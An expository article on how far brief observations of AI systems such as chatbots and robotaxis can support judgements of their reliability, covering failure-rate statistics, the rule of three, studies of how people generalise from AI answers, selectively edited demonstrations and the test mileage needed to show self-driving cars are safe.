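# Judging the reliability of AI systems from brief observations

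## What is inferred when someone judges an AI system from a brief look?

Most people who decide whether to trust an artificial intelligence (AI) system have seen very little of it. They have watched a demonstration, ridden in a self-driving car or asked a chatbot a few questions, and from that they judge how the system will behave in situations they have not seen. Statisticians and reliability engineers treat this as a problem of inference, and study how far a small number of observed cases can support a claim about a large number of unobserved ones. Engineers faced this problem before AI, in the software that controls spacecraft and nuclear reactors, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. The general public now faces it too, with self-driving cars and chatbots.

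Suppose a passenger hails a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver, on a dry afternoon. The car covers four miles in twenty minutes, stops at the lights, lets a cyclist pass and pulls up at the right door. The passenger concludes that these cars are safe. This implies that the company's cars will carry people without dangerous error on other trips, in other parts of the city, at night, in rain and next year.

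Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a recipe, a film, a spreadsheet formula, a train connection and a historical date, and thinks all five answers are good. She concludes that the chatbot gets things right, and a week later she asks it whether two medicines are safe to take together. She has observed only five answers that seemed good to her, just as the passenger observed only one trip and noticed nothing wrong, and anything either of them concludes beyond that is inference.

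### Capability, reliability and failure rate

The ride shows that the car can make that trip, and the answers show that the chatbot can handle questions like those five. Both are evidence of *capability*, which is what a system can do at least some of the time. One genuine success is enough to prove capability, but it cannot prove *reliability*, which is how consistently a system does what it should over a stated range of conditions and a stated amount of use. A pocket calculator, for example, has little capability but great reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) stress in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that a highly capable system can be unreliable and that a modest one can be dependable within its limits.

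Reliability is also narrower than trustworthiness, which includes privacy, transparency, accountability and human oversight as well, according to *Update Opacity* (2026). A chatbot could answer every question correctly and still leak what its users type.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, defines reliability as the ability to perform as required "without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". The word means little if either the interval or the conditions are left out. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers of space software, writes reliability as R(t), the probability that a system does not fail within time t, so it has no value until t is specified. For example, a car that is very likely to finish today's trip without trouble may be very unlikely to finish ten years of trips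 without trouble.

A system's *failure rate*, the number of failures per mile, answer, task or other unit of use, also depends on the conditions in which it is used. If a chatbot gets one in 1,000 everyday questions wrong and one in ten tax questions wrong, someone who asks about tax 1% of the time will get about two wrong answers per 1,000 questions. An accountant who asks the same chatbot about tax half the time will get about fifty, a failure rate about 25 times higher. Strigini and Littlewood call the mix of inputs a system receives, with the probability of each, its operational profile. They note that different users of the same computer operating system can experience very different reliability because their operational profiles differ.

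*Operating conditions* are the places, users, inputs and circumstances in which people use or test a system. Makers of self-driving cars have to state the conditions they designed the car for, which are called the operational design domain. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry from the British standards body BSI, includes limits of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain road and traffic features. Chatbots rarely come with such definite conditions, and people type whatever they like into them.

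Arguments about AI systems often use two kinds of evidence. A *demonstration* is a short display of a system at work, often chosen or arranged by its maker. A *test record* is a log of use that records both the failures and the amount of use in which they occurred. People leave out the amount of use, but twelve failures in a hundred miles is a much higher rate than twelve in a million miles. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) insist in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a failure count is not a rate without the number of miles, task-hours or tool calls. By this standard, the passenger and the chatbot user each have a test record, his with one entry and hers with five.

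### Three steps from a few cases to a verdict

Both verdicts combine three separate inferences: from the observed cases to other cases of the same kind, from those to cases under different conditions, and from the present version of the system to later ones. Any of these inferences can be wrong even if the others are right.

**Other cases of the same kind.** Suppose the user only ever wants help with recipes, films and the like. Her five questions then support a guess about the next five hundred if they are a representative sample, meaning that each kind of question appears about as often as it does in her real use. Strigini and Littlewood's method depends on this condition, so testers draw the test cases at random, with the same probabilities that the cases have in operation. A maker who picks the questions for a demonstration doesn't meet this condition. The same gap exists in professional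 testing, where NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) separates benchmark accuracy, the score on a test's fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, the score a system would get across the wider population of similar questions. The user's chatbot has a benchmark accuracy of 100% on her five questions, but she cares about its generalized accuracy.

The trials must also be independent, so that the result of one does not change the odds for the next. Five questions about the same film are closer to one trial than to five, because a chatbot that knows the film will tend to get all five right. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, say the standard mathematics applies only if a program carries nothing over from one run to the next. But a chatbot normally uses the earlier exchanges in a conversation to produce its next answer, so an early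 mistake can lead to later ones.

**Different conditions.** The passenger rode on a dry afternoon and drew a conclusion about rain. This assumes that rain doesn't change the failure rate, and the ride provides no evidence for that. Ladkin and Littlewood require the inputs in the new use to have the same distribution as those in the old record, identical and not just similar. Their example is software with a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. That combination never occurs in the operating history, which contains no failures. A customer who occasionally sends it will see the software occasionally fail, even if all their other inputs match the history.

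In one reported case, a developer had deliberately avoided making a piece of software depend on satellite positioning (GPS) signals, and assured assessors that it did not use them at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended. GPS signals had always been available before, so nobody knew that the software depended on them.

Guidance from the University of York calls for assurance that a self-driving car drives safely within its defined conditions, and that it detects when those conditions no longer hold and then reaches a safe state, for instance by handing control to a human. A smooth ride that stays entirely within those conditions does not test the second ability.

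Someone who judges an AI system from a brief look may also be judging its later versions. The passenger's "these cars" includes next year's cars, and the user's "the chatbot" includes whatever model has that name next month. Both assume that the system will stay the same. Companies update AI products often, sometimes with no sign that a user would notice. Pan and colleagues hold that evidence expires when the model, the documents it draws on or its software tools change, and that even a new prompt or policy calls for new tests of the parts it affects. Updates are usually meant to improve a system, but old evidence may still overstate the new version's reliability, because a repair can introduce new faults, as Strigini and Littlewood warn about software in general.

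All three moves start from the observations, so they need an observer who can recognise a failure. Software testers use the word "oracle" for whoever or whatever decides whether a run passed, and Strigini and Littlewood admit that real oracles both miss real failures and report false ones. The passenger in the back seat may not have seen that the car passed a pedestrian too closely. The chatbot user has a worse problem, because she can check only the answers to questions she already knows something about, and she will rely on the chatbot mainly for the others.

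### The chance of seeing nothing go wrong

Suppose, generously, that all these assumptions hold. Let p be the failure rate per trial and n the number of independent trials. Each trial passes with probability 1 − p, and because the trials are independent the probabilities multiply. The chance of seeing no failure at all is therefore

(1 − p)^n

If a chatbot gets one answer in a hundred wrong, p is 1%, and the chance of seeing no mistakes in five questions is 0.99^5, or about 95%. So about nineteen out of every twenty people who try five questions each will see no mistake. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates and amounts of use.

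| Failure rate per trial | No failure in 1 trial | No failure in 5 trials | No failure in 100 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 3% | practically 0% |
| 1 in 10 | 90% | 59% | 0.003% |
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.95% | 99% |

A brief look is usually enough to identify a bad system, since a chatbot that fails half the time will almost certainly fail at least once in five questions. But it can barely distinguish between systems that rarely fail. A chatbot that fails once in 100 answers has a 95% chance of answering all five questions well, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 99.95% chance. The second fails a hundred times less often, but a user who asked each of them five questions would nearly always see no difference.

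The 95% is the chance that a chatbot with a 1% failure rate gives five good answers. It is easy to misread as the chance that the chatbot is good. Finding the highest failure rate that a run of good answers leaves open requires a confidence bound.

The formula also gives the system's reliability over a period of use: if n is the number of times someone will rely on the system, its chance of making no errors is (1 − p)^n. The chatbot that looked flawless to nineteen people in twenty has a 37% chance of answering 100 questions without an error. In Ladkin and Littlewood's version of the calculation, the average number of trials to the first failure is 1/p, which here is 100 questions.

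When the assumptions fail, a casual observer usually learns less from a few good answers than the formula implies. If the five questions are so alike that the chatbot gets either all of them right or all of them wrong, the chance of five correct answers at a 1% failure rate rises from 95% to 99%, which makes them even weaker evidence of reliability. If a chatbot is wrong one time in ten but the user recognises only half of its errors, the chance that she notices no errors in five answers rises from 59% to 77%. However, a tester who deliberately asks harder questions than ordinary users do can learn more from five good answers than the formula implies.

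Rabanser and colleagues raise a deeper objection: the classical methods for estimating failure rates do not transfer directly to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps. An agent may reach the right result in an unsafe way, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. Nobody can list in advance the web pages and instructions it will encounter, so there is no fixed mix of inputs over which to calculate a rate. The environment it works in also changes over time. This is a strong argument against publishing a single failure rate for an agent or a chatbot in general. It also applies to the user who has seen only five answers, because she has so little evidence that she depends on the methods' assumptions more than anyone else does.

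### How low the failure rate has to be

Whether a 1% failure rate is good depends on how much harm a failure does. Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, so a rare failure can carry more risk than a common one. It also depends on whether a person can catch the system's errors before they do harm. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks may be a useful assistant, because a person checks its work, but unacceptable as a system that acts alone. As an extreme case, they cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which a passenger could not verify from the cabin.

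A failure that individual users rarely see can still happen many times across all users. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer once in 10,000, someone who asks it ten questions a day will wait 1,000 days on average, nearly three years, for the first one. Among people who have each had 1,000 answers, about nine in ten will have seen no harmful answer and will truthfully report that they have never had a problem. Yet if the same chatbot gives a billion answers, the expected number of harmful ones is 100,000. A user deciding whether to ask one more question and an official deciding whether to allow the product can therefore reasonably reach different decisions from the same failure rate.

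### Who judges, and from what evidence

Evaluators, specialists who test AI systems for companies, universities and governments, usually have benchmark results. They know the right answers, control the conditions and can run the same task many times. However, NIST observes that they often report a single accuracy figure without making clear whether it describes the benchmark or the wider population of questions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also cautions that one successful run may be luck. The main thing evaluators lack is a record of the system in ordinary use.

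Regulators see more of a system's behavior than someone who takes a brief look, but largely through what companies file. California, for example, requires companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, which are times when the system or the safety driver switches off the autonomous mode. Pan and colleagues can calculate rates from these reports because the reports come with mileage figures, but they find no comparable public record of failures and amount of use for chatbots and agents. Detailed field data often stay with the developers.

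The public judges AI systems from its own rides and conversations, the demonstrations that companies choose to show, and the news. A news story about a crash or an absurd answer establishes that a failure happened, and a demonstration establishes that a success happened, but neither includes a count of the uneventful trips and answers. Most people habitually judge the whole system from the single case without asking for that count.

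## How do people generalise from what they have seen?

People learn from dealing with one another to judge someone's general ability from a single case, and among people this usually works. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2017) gives everyday examples. A visitor to a foreign city asks a stranger for directions, gets a confident and sensible answer, and goes on to ask how to pay on the local buses. A customer in a hardware store asks an employee for electrical fittings, is sent to the garden tools, and looks for a different employee to ask about bathroom fixtures. The visitor and the customer have each seen one *performance*, a single task done well or badly. From it they estimate *competence*, the much wider range of things that a person who performs like that can usually do.

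The estimate tends to be good because human abilities go together in familiar ways. Someone who can direct a visitor across town has probably lived there for a while and taken the bus. The visitor has heard only one answer from this stranger, so nearly all the evidence comes from having dealt with thousands of other people and learned which abilities go together.

People generalise about AI systems from their experience with other people, which can mislead them. Brooks gives the example of software that labels a photo "people playing Frisbee in a park". A person who said that could also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether a three-month-old baby can play, but the image-labelling systems of 2017 could not answer questions at all. Brooks had made the same complaint about chess programs in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), because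 they could beat any human but could not explain why a move was good.

A present-day chatbot can now answer all those questions about the Frisbee photo, and Brooks's description of the AI of 2017 as "incredibly narrow" does not fit a product that writes code, translates and plans holidays. But this breadth gives people more performances to generalise from, and the chatbot's abilities may still be combined in unfamiliar ways. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, give the example of ChatGPT, which passed a business school exam but miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", a mistake that hardly anyone who could pass that exam would make.

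People seem to generalise less cautiously about a machine than about a person, although the reverse would be more sensible. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 online workers answer trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set of twelve, participants estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI system. The researchers had picked AI systems whose accuracy in each topic was close to the other people's, so the AI's performance was about as uneven as theirs. Participants still expected the AI's scores in the four topics to be much more strongly correlated than a person's, even after repeatedly seeing its real scores. Those who got no feedback expected the AI to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of twelve, compared with 0.8 for another person. These expectations may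 be stronger for trivia than for other tasks, since people already think of computers as good at retrieving facts.

### When a better system does worse

People who generalise from an AI system's answers also decide what to ask it next, and so which of its failures they will encounter. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They define a *human generalization function*, b(x | x′, f), as how likely a person thinks system f is to answer question x correctly after seeing its answer to a different question x′.

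Their example has two systems, here called A and B. System A answers every arithmetic question correctly but can't answer anything else. System B answers every arithmetic and multivariable calculus question correctly, but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn before multivariable calculus. B is therefore better than A at multivariable calculus and at least as good at everything else. A user tries both and correctly concludes that A can only do arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that B can do mathematics in general. If she then gives A only arithmetic questions and B an equal number of each of the three kinds, A gets everything right and B gets a third of its questions wrong.

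For every 100 questions of each kind, B gives her 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, while A gives her 100 right answers. She should still prefer B if a wrong answer harms her less than a right one helps her. If it harms her more, she would have done better with A, the weaker system.

Vafa and colleagues asked participants how likely an unnamed language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) was to answer a question correctly. They then showed participants a model's answer to another question and asked them to estimate again. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests for language models, covering subjects such as mathematics, literature, law and business. The survey produced 18,972 of these before-and-after judgements.

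Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change of belief. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to choose most of the later pairs. Given one pair that had changed beliefs and one that had not, BERT ranked them correctly 81% of the time, so people must generalise in fairly consistent ways. They also react more to failure than to success. BERT's predicted chance of a change of belief averaged 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would do little to raise people's confidence in a system's ability to answer chemistry questions, but a wrong answer would lower it.

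Vafa and colleagues then compared such expectations with the actual answers of eight language models. The score for one question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

where b is the person's confidence that the model will be right, and y is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Confidence in right answers earns credit, and so does doubt about wrong ones, with α setting how much more the doubt counts. If α is 1 they count equally, which suits someone who would use a model whenever they are more than 50% confident in it. If α is 99, the score suits someone who insists on 99% confidence because mistakes are costly. The table gives the averages for three of the models, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

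| Model | 50% threshold | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, ranked first at the 50% threshold but last at 99%, while the order was reversed for Alpaca, a small model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so that people use them where they fail.

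The reversal is small, though. At the 99% threshold, nearly all of the score comes from questions that a model gets wrong, so the score is close to people's average doubt about those questions. This suggests that people would have been a little over 60% confident in the wrong answers of both GPT-4 and Alpaca. The confidence figures are also BERT's estimates of what people would think, over 500 sampled pairs of questions. All eight models date from 2023 and far stronger ones have replaced them, so the ranking is out of date. The more durable result is that seeing one answer did very little to show people where any of the models would fail.

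### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People make such misjudgements partly because they rank tasks by how hard humans find them, which Dreyfuss and Raux call *human projection*. In their account, people assume that a single level of ability underlies everything a system does. They therefore take success at a hard task as strong evidence of high ability, because weak performers seldom manage it, and failure at an easy task as strong evidence of low ability, because strong performers seldom fail at it. Examiners are right to judge pupils this way, but the reasoning misleads when the tasks that are hard for people differ from those that are hard for the system.

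Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school mathematics problems to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. It solved 82% of them, and did about as well on problems that most people got wrong as on those that nearly everyone got right. But the 911 participants who predicted its results expected it to do worse on the harder problems. Their expectations fell with difficulty about half as steeply as those of 222 others who predicted a human's results, so they allowed for some difference between ChatGPT and people, but not enough. Participants lowered their estimates more when they saw ChatGPT fail a problem that people find easy, and raised them more when they saw it solve one that people find hard.

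The same thing happened with a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents and expectant parents some of its mistakes. All were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might have made. If someone asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where in the car to install one is an understandable misreading, while advice on baby food is baffling. Trust and expected performance fell much further after baffling mistakes. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen baffling mistakes chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who had seen understandable ones. Yet parents had rated a large majority of the chatbot's answers as highly useful.

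More experience does not necessarily correct this. In another experiment, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. Humans did better on one set of problems (78% against the AI's 66%) and the AI did better on the other (66% against 23%), so it was best to use both. At the end, 34% of participants still chose the AI for every problem when it had a name and human mannerisms, compared with 15% when the experimenters had described it as a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

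Projection also affects what people expect before they have seen a system do anything. In a January 2025 experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026), 300 people made economic choices, such as how much of 100 tokens to bet or to give to a stranger, and then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, their average prediction was closer to the average human choice than to GPT-4o's. Individuals also expected the AI to choose much as they had, and regular users of AI predicted no better than others. When 300 different people predicted human choices instead, they relied on their own preferences about as much but were substantially more accurate, because other people really are similar to them.

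### How far do observed errors move people?

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) did not find that errors on easy tasks put people off more than errors on hard ones, although they had expected to. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams from written prompts and saw it make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants could then bid for a chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it drew the right diagram. A random draw set the price, and participants paid it only if they had bid at least that much, so it was in their interest to bid what the chance was worth to them.

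Average bids were $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. They were $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

This does not refute Dreyfuss and Raux. Anthis and colleagues designed their study to detect differences of about $0.05, so it could have missed a smaller one. Errors on easy diagrams did significantly reduce how useful participants said they expected AI to be. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones. The amount of evidence may also matter. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw a single result before revising their mathematics predictions, so they had almost nothing but the kind of task to base them on. Participants in the diagram study saw ten results and then a summary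 with the percentage of errors, which probably drew their attention to the number of errors.

The bids also spanned only six cents. A participant who took the observed error rate at face value, and cared only about expected earnings, would have bid 90%, 70% or 50% of the prize ($0.45, $0.35 or $0.25), a range of 20 cents.

People may have bid this way for reasons other than underreacting to what they saw. Participants had to write their own prompts, so someone who thought the tool was excellent might still doubt their own ability to instruct it. That would lower bids most where the tool looked best, which is what happened. Some people also dislike gambling even at fair odds. And ten diagrams are a small sample, so a sensible person would still give some weight to their earlier opinion. If that opinion carried as much weight as 23 observed diagrams, seeing five errors instead of one should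 have changed the bid by only six cents. Anthis and colleagues did not measure that weight, so the bids alone cannot show that people underreacted.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured how far people revise their beliefs about an AI's accuracy after watching it work. They asked 240 people how their estimate of the AI's accuracy would change if its next answer were right, and if it were wrong. They used the replies to calculate how far each person's belief should move under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Participants then saw the AI do ten tasks each in grammar checking, travel planning and answering questions about pictures. Their beliefs moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as the formula required. People may exaggerate when they say how they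 would react to one answer, in which case the real shortfall is smaller.

Participants also carried their opinions from one kind of task to the next. If someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was ten points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, because they set the accuracy of the three tasks separately, at 30%, 60% and 90%. This seems too strict, since participants did not know how the accuracies were set, and with a real assistant, good work on one task is some evidence about another. The risk is that a student who has found a chatbot good at grammar will trust its travel plans for the same reason.

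### Failures nobody has seen yet

Slow updating makes people cling to what they already believe, but rare failures raise a different problem, because most people have never experienced one. In one problem from *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev, 2004), people chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32, which is slightly worse on average. Some participants read these odds, while others had to learn them by pressing two buttons as often as they liked and seeing what came up. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

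Most of the samplers stopped early, typically after about fifteen presses across the two buttons, or about seven per button. In seven presses, the chance of never seeing a 10% event is 48%, so many of them had no reason to think the large loss existed. People who try a new AI system are in the same position, except that the failures that matter are often much rarer than one in ten.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports what looks like the opposite. Participants could stake a bonus on forecasts from either a statistical model or a human. Those who had first watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make errors, chose it less often than those who had not, even if they had also seen it beat the human. They had seen a series of imperfect forecasts, although accounts of this research often say that people abandon an algorithm after one mistake. Participants forgave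 a human forecaster's errors more readily.

Some users of a system can overlook its rare failures while others avoid it after seeing one. Suppose many people each ask five questions of a chatbot that fails 1% of the time. About one in twenty will see an error rate of 20% or more, and the rest will see a rate of zero, so nobody observes the true rate. Even if everyone reasons directly from what they saw, those who saw no errors have reason to trust the chatbot too much, and those who saw any have reason to trust it too little.

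Neglect should therefore dominate when people have used a system too few times to be likely to have seen it fail. The chance of having seen at least one failure passes 50% after about 0.7/p uses, where p is the failure rate. That is about 70 answers for a chatbot that errs once in 100, and about 7,000 for one that errs once in 10,000. Many users will never get 7,000 answers from any one version.

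Aversion also requires that people recognise the failure and have an alternative. Dietvorst and colleagues met both conditions by telling participants the true outcomes and always letting them choose a human forecaster. Someone who cannot tell that a chatbot's medical answers are wrong goes on trusting the chatbot, however many errors it has made. Aversion should be strongest when someone with little experience of a system sees it fail at something any person could do. Even then it has limits, since people who had watched the diagram tool fail half the time still bid $0.21 for a chance worth about $0.25.

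### Can people learn where a system fails?

If people generalise badly because they do not know a system's weak spots, teaching them those weak spots might help. In an earlier attempt, people who learned a language model's error patterns did not answer test questions more accurately with the model's help. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) argue in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person may know that a model is weak on some subject and still have no better answer of their own.

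They measured instead whether people could predict the failures. Twenty participants said whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, studied descriptions of its strengths and weaknesses, and then judged the same questions again. Eighteen of them improved, but the results varied by topic. Accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on general facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because participants applied the descriptions to questions that they did not fit. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and the study had no untaught group to show how much people improve just by seeing the questions twice. Teaching looks promising on this evidence, but the study does not establish that it works.

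Learning where a system fails may also get harder as systems improve. Stringham and colleagues looked for skills in school mathematics at which a model failed at least one time in three, since a user could learn to avoid those. They found five such skills for GPT-3.5, accounting for 37.6% of its errors, and one for the more capable GPT-4o, accounting for 11.2%. The better model made fewer errors, but a smaller share of them fell into a pattern that a user could remember. What a user learns about one version may also be wrong for the next.

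### Chosen successes and chosen failures

The experiments above at least showed people a sample that the researchers had not picked to flatter the system. A company that makes a promotional video is under no such restriction. Suppose a robot folds a shirt properly only 20% of the time, and the company films ten attempts. The chance that at least one of them is good is

1 − 0.8^10 = 89%

The company can publish that take unedited. A far better robot that succeeds 90% of the time would almost certainly produce a good take too. The better robot is only about 1.1 times as likely as the bad one to produce such a video, so the video hardly helps a viewer tell them apart. A single live attempt, which the audience sees whatever happens, is much better evidence, because the better robot is 4.5 times as likely to succeed. Viewers should therefore want to know how many attempts a demonstration took,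 but makers seldom tell them.

Tesla's self-driving video of October 2016 shows how much a brief demonstration can leave out. It opened with a caption stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. In sworn testimony reported by Reuters in January 2023, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, said that the car followed a predetermined route that Tesla had mapped in three dimensions, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while the team was trying to show it parking itself. He also testified that the video was meant to portray what was possible to build, not what customers could then buy. Viewers who took it as evidence about the cars on sale were generalising from a different system under different conditions.

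A demonstration proves that an AI system has a capability only if the system did what viewers think they saw it do. In Google's Gemini video of December 2023, the model appeared to watch a person's hands and chat about them aloud in real time, but Google acknowledged to Bloomberg that it had given the model still images and typed prompts. Gemini also seemed to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from the hand movements alone. According to Google's own written account of the exercise, the model had received a picture of all three hand shapes and a hint that it was a game.

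Users make the opposite selection, posting a chatbot's most absurd answers and ignoring the thousands of ordinary ones. If people ask a chatbot ten million questions, a failure rate of one in 1,000 produces 10,000 failures, and a rate of one in a million still produces ten. Either is enough for a viral post, so readers can learn little from the post about which rate is correct.

People don't share failures at random either. The "strawberry" mistake is funny because a child could do better, while a subtle mistake in tax law is dull and few readers would notice it. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's findings, the failures people share are therefore the ones that lead others to judge everything else the system does most harshly. Some of these failures are still informative, and researchers have built benchmarks out of elementary ones. A viral failure is also easier to check than a company's video,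 because anyone with access to the same version can usually ask the question several times and count how often the system gets it wrong.

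## How much does a run without failures prove?

Ten good answers in a row do not establish a chatbot's failure rate, but they do make very high rates implausible. The *upper confidence bound* is the highest failure rate that such a run leaves open. To find it, start from the chance of a clean run, (1 − p)^n. The higher the failure rate p, the less likely a clean run of n trials becomes. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce the clean run less than 5% of the time, so the bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

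(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After ten answers without a mistake, the 95% upper bound on a chatbot's error rate is about 26%. A chatbot that gets a quarter of its answers wrong still has a 6% chance of answering ten questions correctly in a row, so ten correct answers do not quite rule out an error rate that high.

For longer runs, the equation (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 has a simple approximate solution. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. Since ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, pn ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*.

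| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% confidence bound | Rule of three (3/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.0999% or just under | 0.1% |

Lowering the bound tenfold takes about ten times as many trials without a failure. Someone who wants to rule out an error rate above 1 in 1,000 for medical answers needs about 3,000 correct answers in a row, and has to be able to check every one.

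As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on which rates were plausible before the test, so it isn't necessarily 95%. The bound is also not a best guess of the failure rate. A chatbot that has answered ten questions well may fail far less than 26% of the time, but ten answers are too few to establish a lower bound than that with 95% confidence.

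### What a few trials can expose

A short test can still catch a bad system. If a system fails one time in three, its chance of passing all five trials is (2/3)^5, or 13%. Five trials therefore have an 87% chance of producing at least one failure, and ten have a 98% chance.

A single failure can also be strong evidence. If a chatbot gets one of five questions wrong, the same 5% convention rules out failure rates below about 1%, because a chatbot that reliable would make a mistake in five answers less than 5% of the time. If its maker advertises one error per 10,000 answers, the chance of an error in five answers should be only one in 2,000, so the user has good reason to doubt the claim. These conclusions hold only if the user chose the questions without knowing that the chatbot would fail on them.

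### How many miles would prove a car safe?

The self-driving car failures that matter most are so rare that, by the rule of three, testing for them takes enormous distances. In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) compared self-driving cars with American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They asked how far the cars would have to drive without a failure to show that their failure rate was no higher than the human one, how far to measure their own rate to within 20%, and how far to show that they were better than human drivers.

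| What the driving has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than this, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if this is the true rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% lower than this human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

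The figure of 275 million miles also follows from the rule of three, since human drivers would cause three deaths on average over that distance. In general, to show that a system is at least as reliable as a benchmark, a run without failures has to be long enough that about three failures would be expected at the benchmark's rate.

However, a fleet can be safer than human drivers and still fail this test. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would average 2.4 deaths in 275 million miles, so its chance of having none is only 9%. Once deaths occur, the tester has to compare counts, and 275 million miles is too short a distance to reliably distinguish a fleet that averages 2.4 deaths from human drivers, who average three.

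Longer distances help because chance variation in a count grows only with the square root of the count. After 5 billion miles, human drivers would average 54 deaths and the better fleet 43. That gap of 11 is just large enough for statistical significance, given a typical chance variation of about 6.6. With so narrow a margin, the better fleet would pass only about half the time. Kalra and Paddock therefore estimate that it would need 11 billion miles to pass 80% of the time. A fleet only 5% better than people would need 215 billion miles for the same chance of passing.

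"Driving to Safety", a 2016 RAND report, concluded that companies could not establish the safety of self-driving cars by test driving alone. Its calculation assumed 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour, a larger fleet than any known at the time. That fleet would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Google's 55 test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then.

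The arithmetic still holds, but the view of what is practical is out of date. *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari, 2026) reports that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has driven over 200 million miles autonomously. That is more than the 161 million miles needed to show a 20% improvement in injuries, but far less than the 11 billion needed to show the same for deaths. Showing a larger improvement would take fewer miles. The 2016 argument about timing has held up better, because a regulator deciding whether to let a new company's cars carry passengers has no such record to consult.

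### Tesla's 380,000 miles

On 22 July 2026, Tesla's AI chief said that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car and had "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Taken at face value, this claim gives an upper 95% confidence bound of 3/0.38, or about 7.9 notable incidents per million miles.

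One estimate for human drivers is 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles. Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would average 1.5 such crashes in 380,000 miles and would have a 21% chance of having none. Showing that the cars were no worse than human drivers would take about 740,000 miles without a crash.

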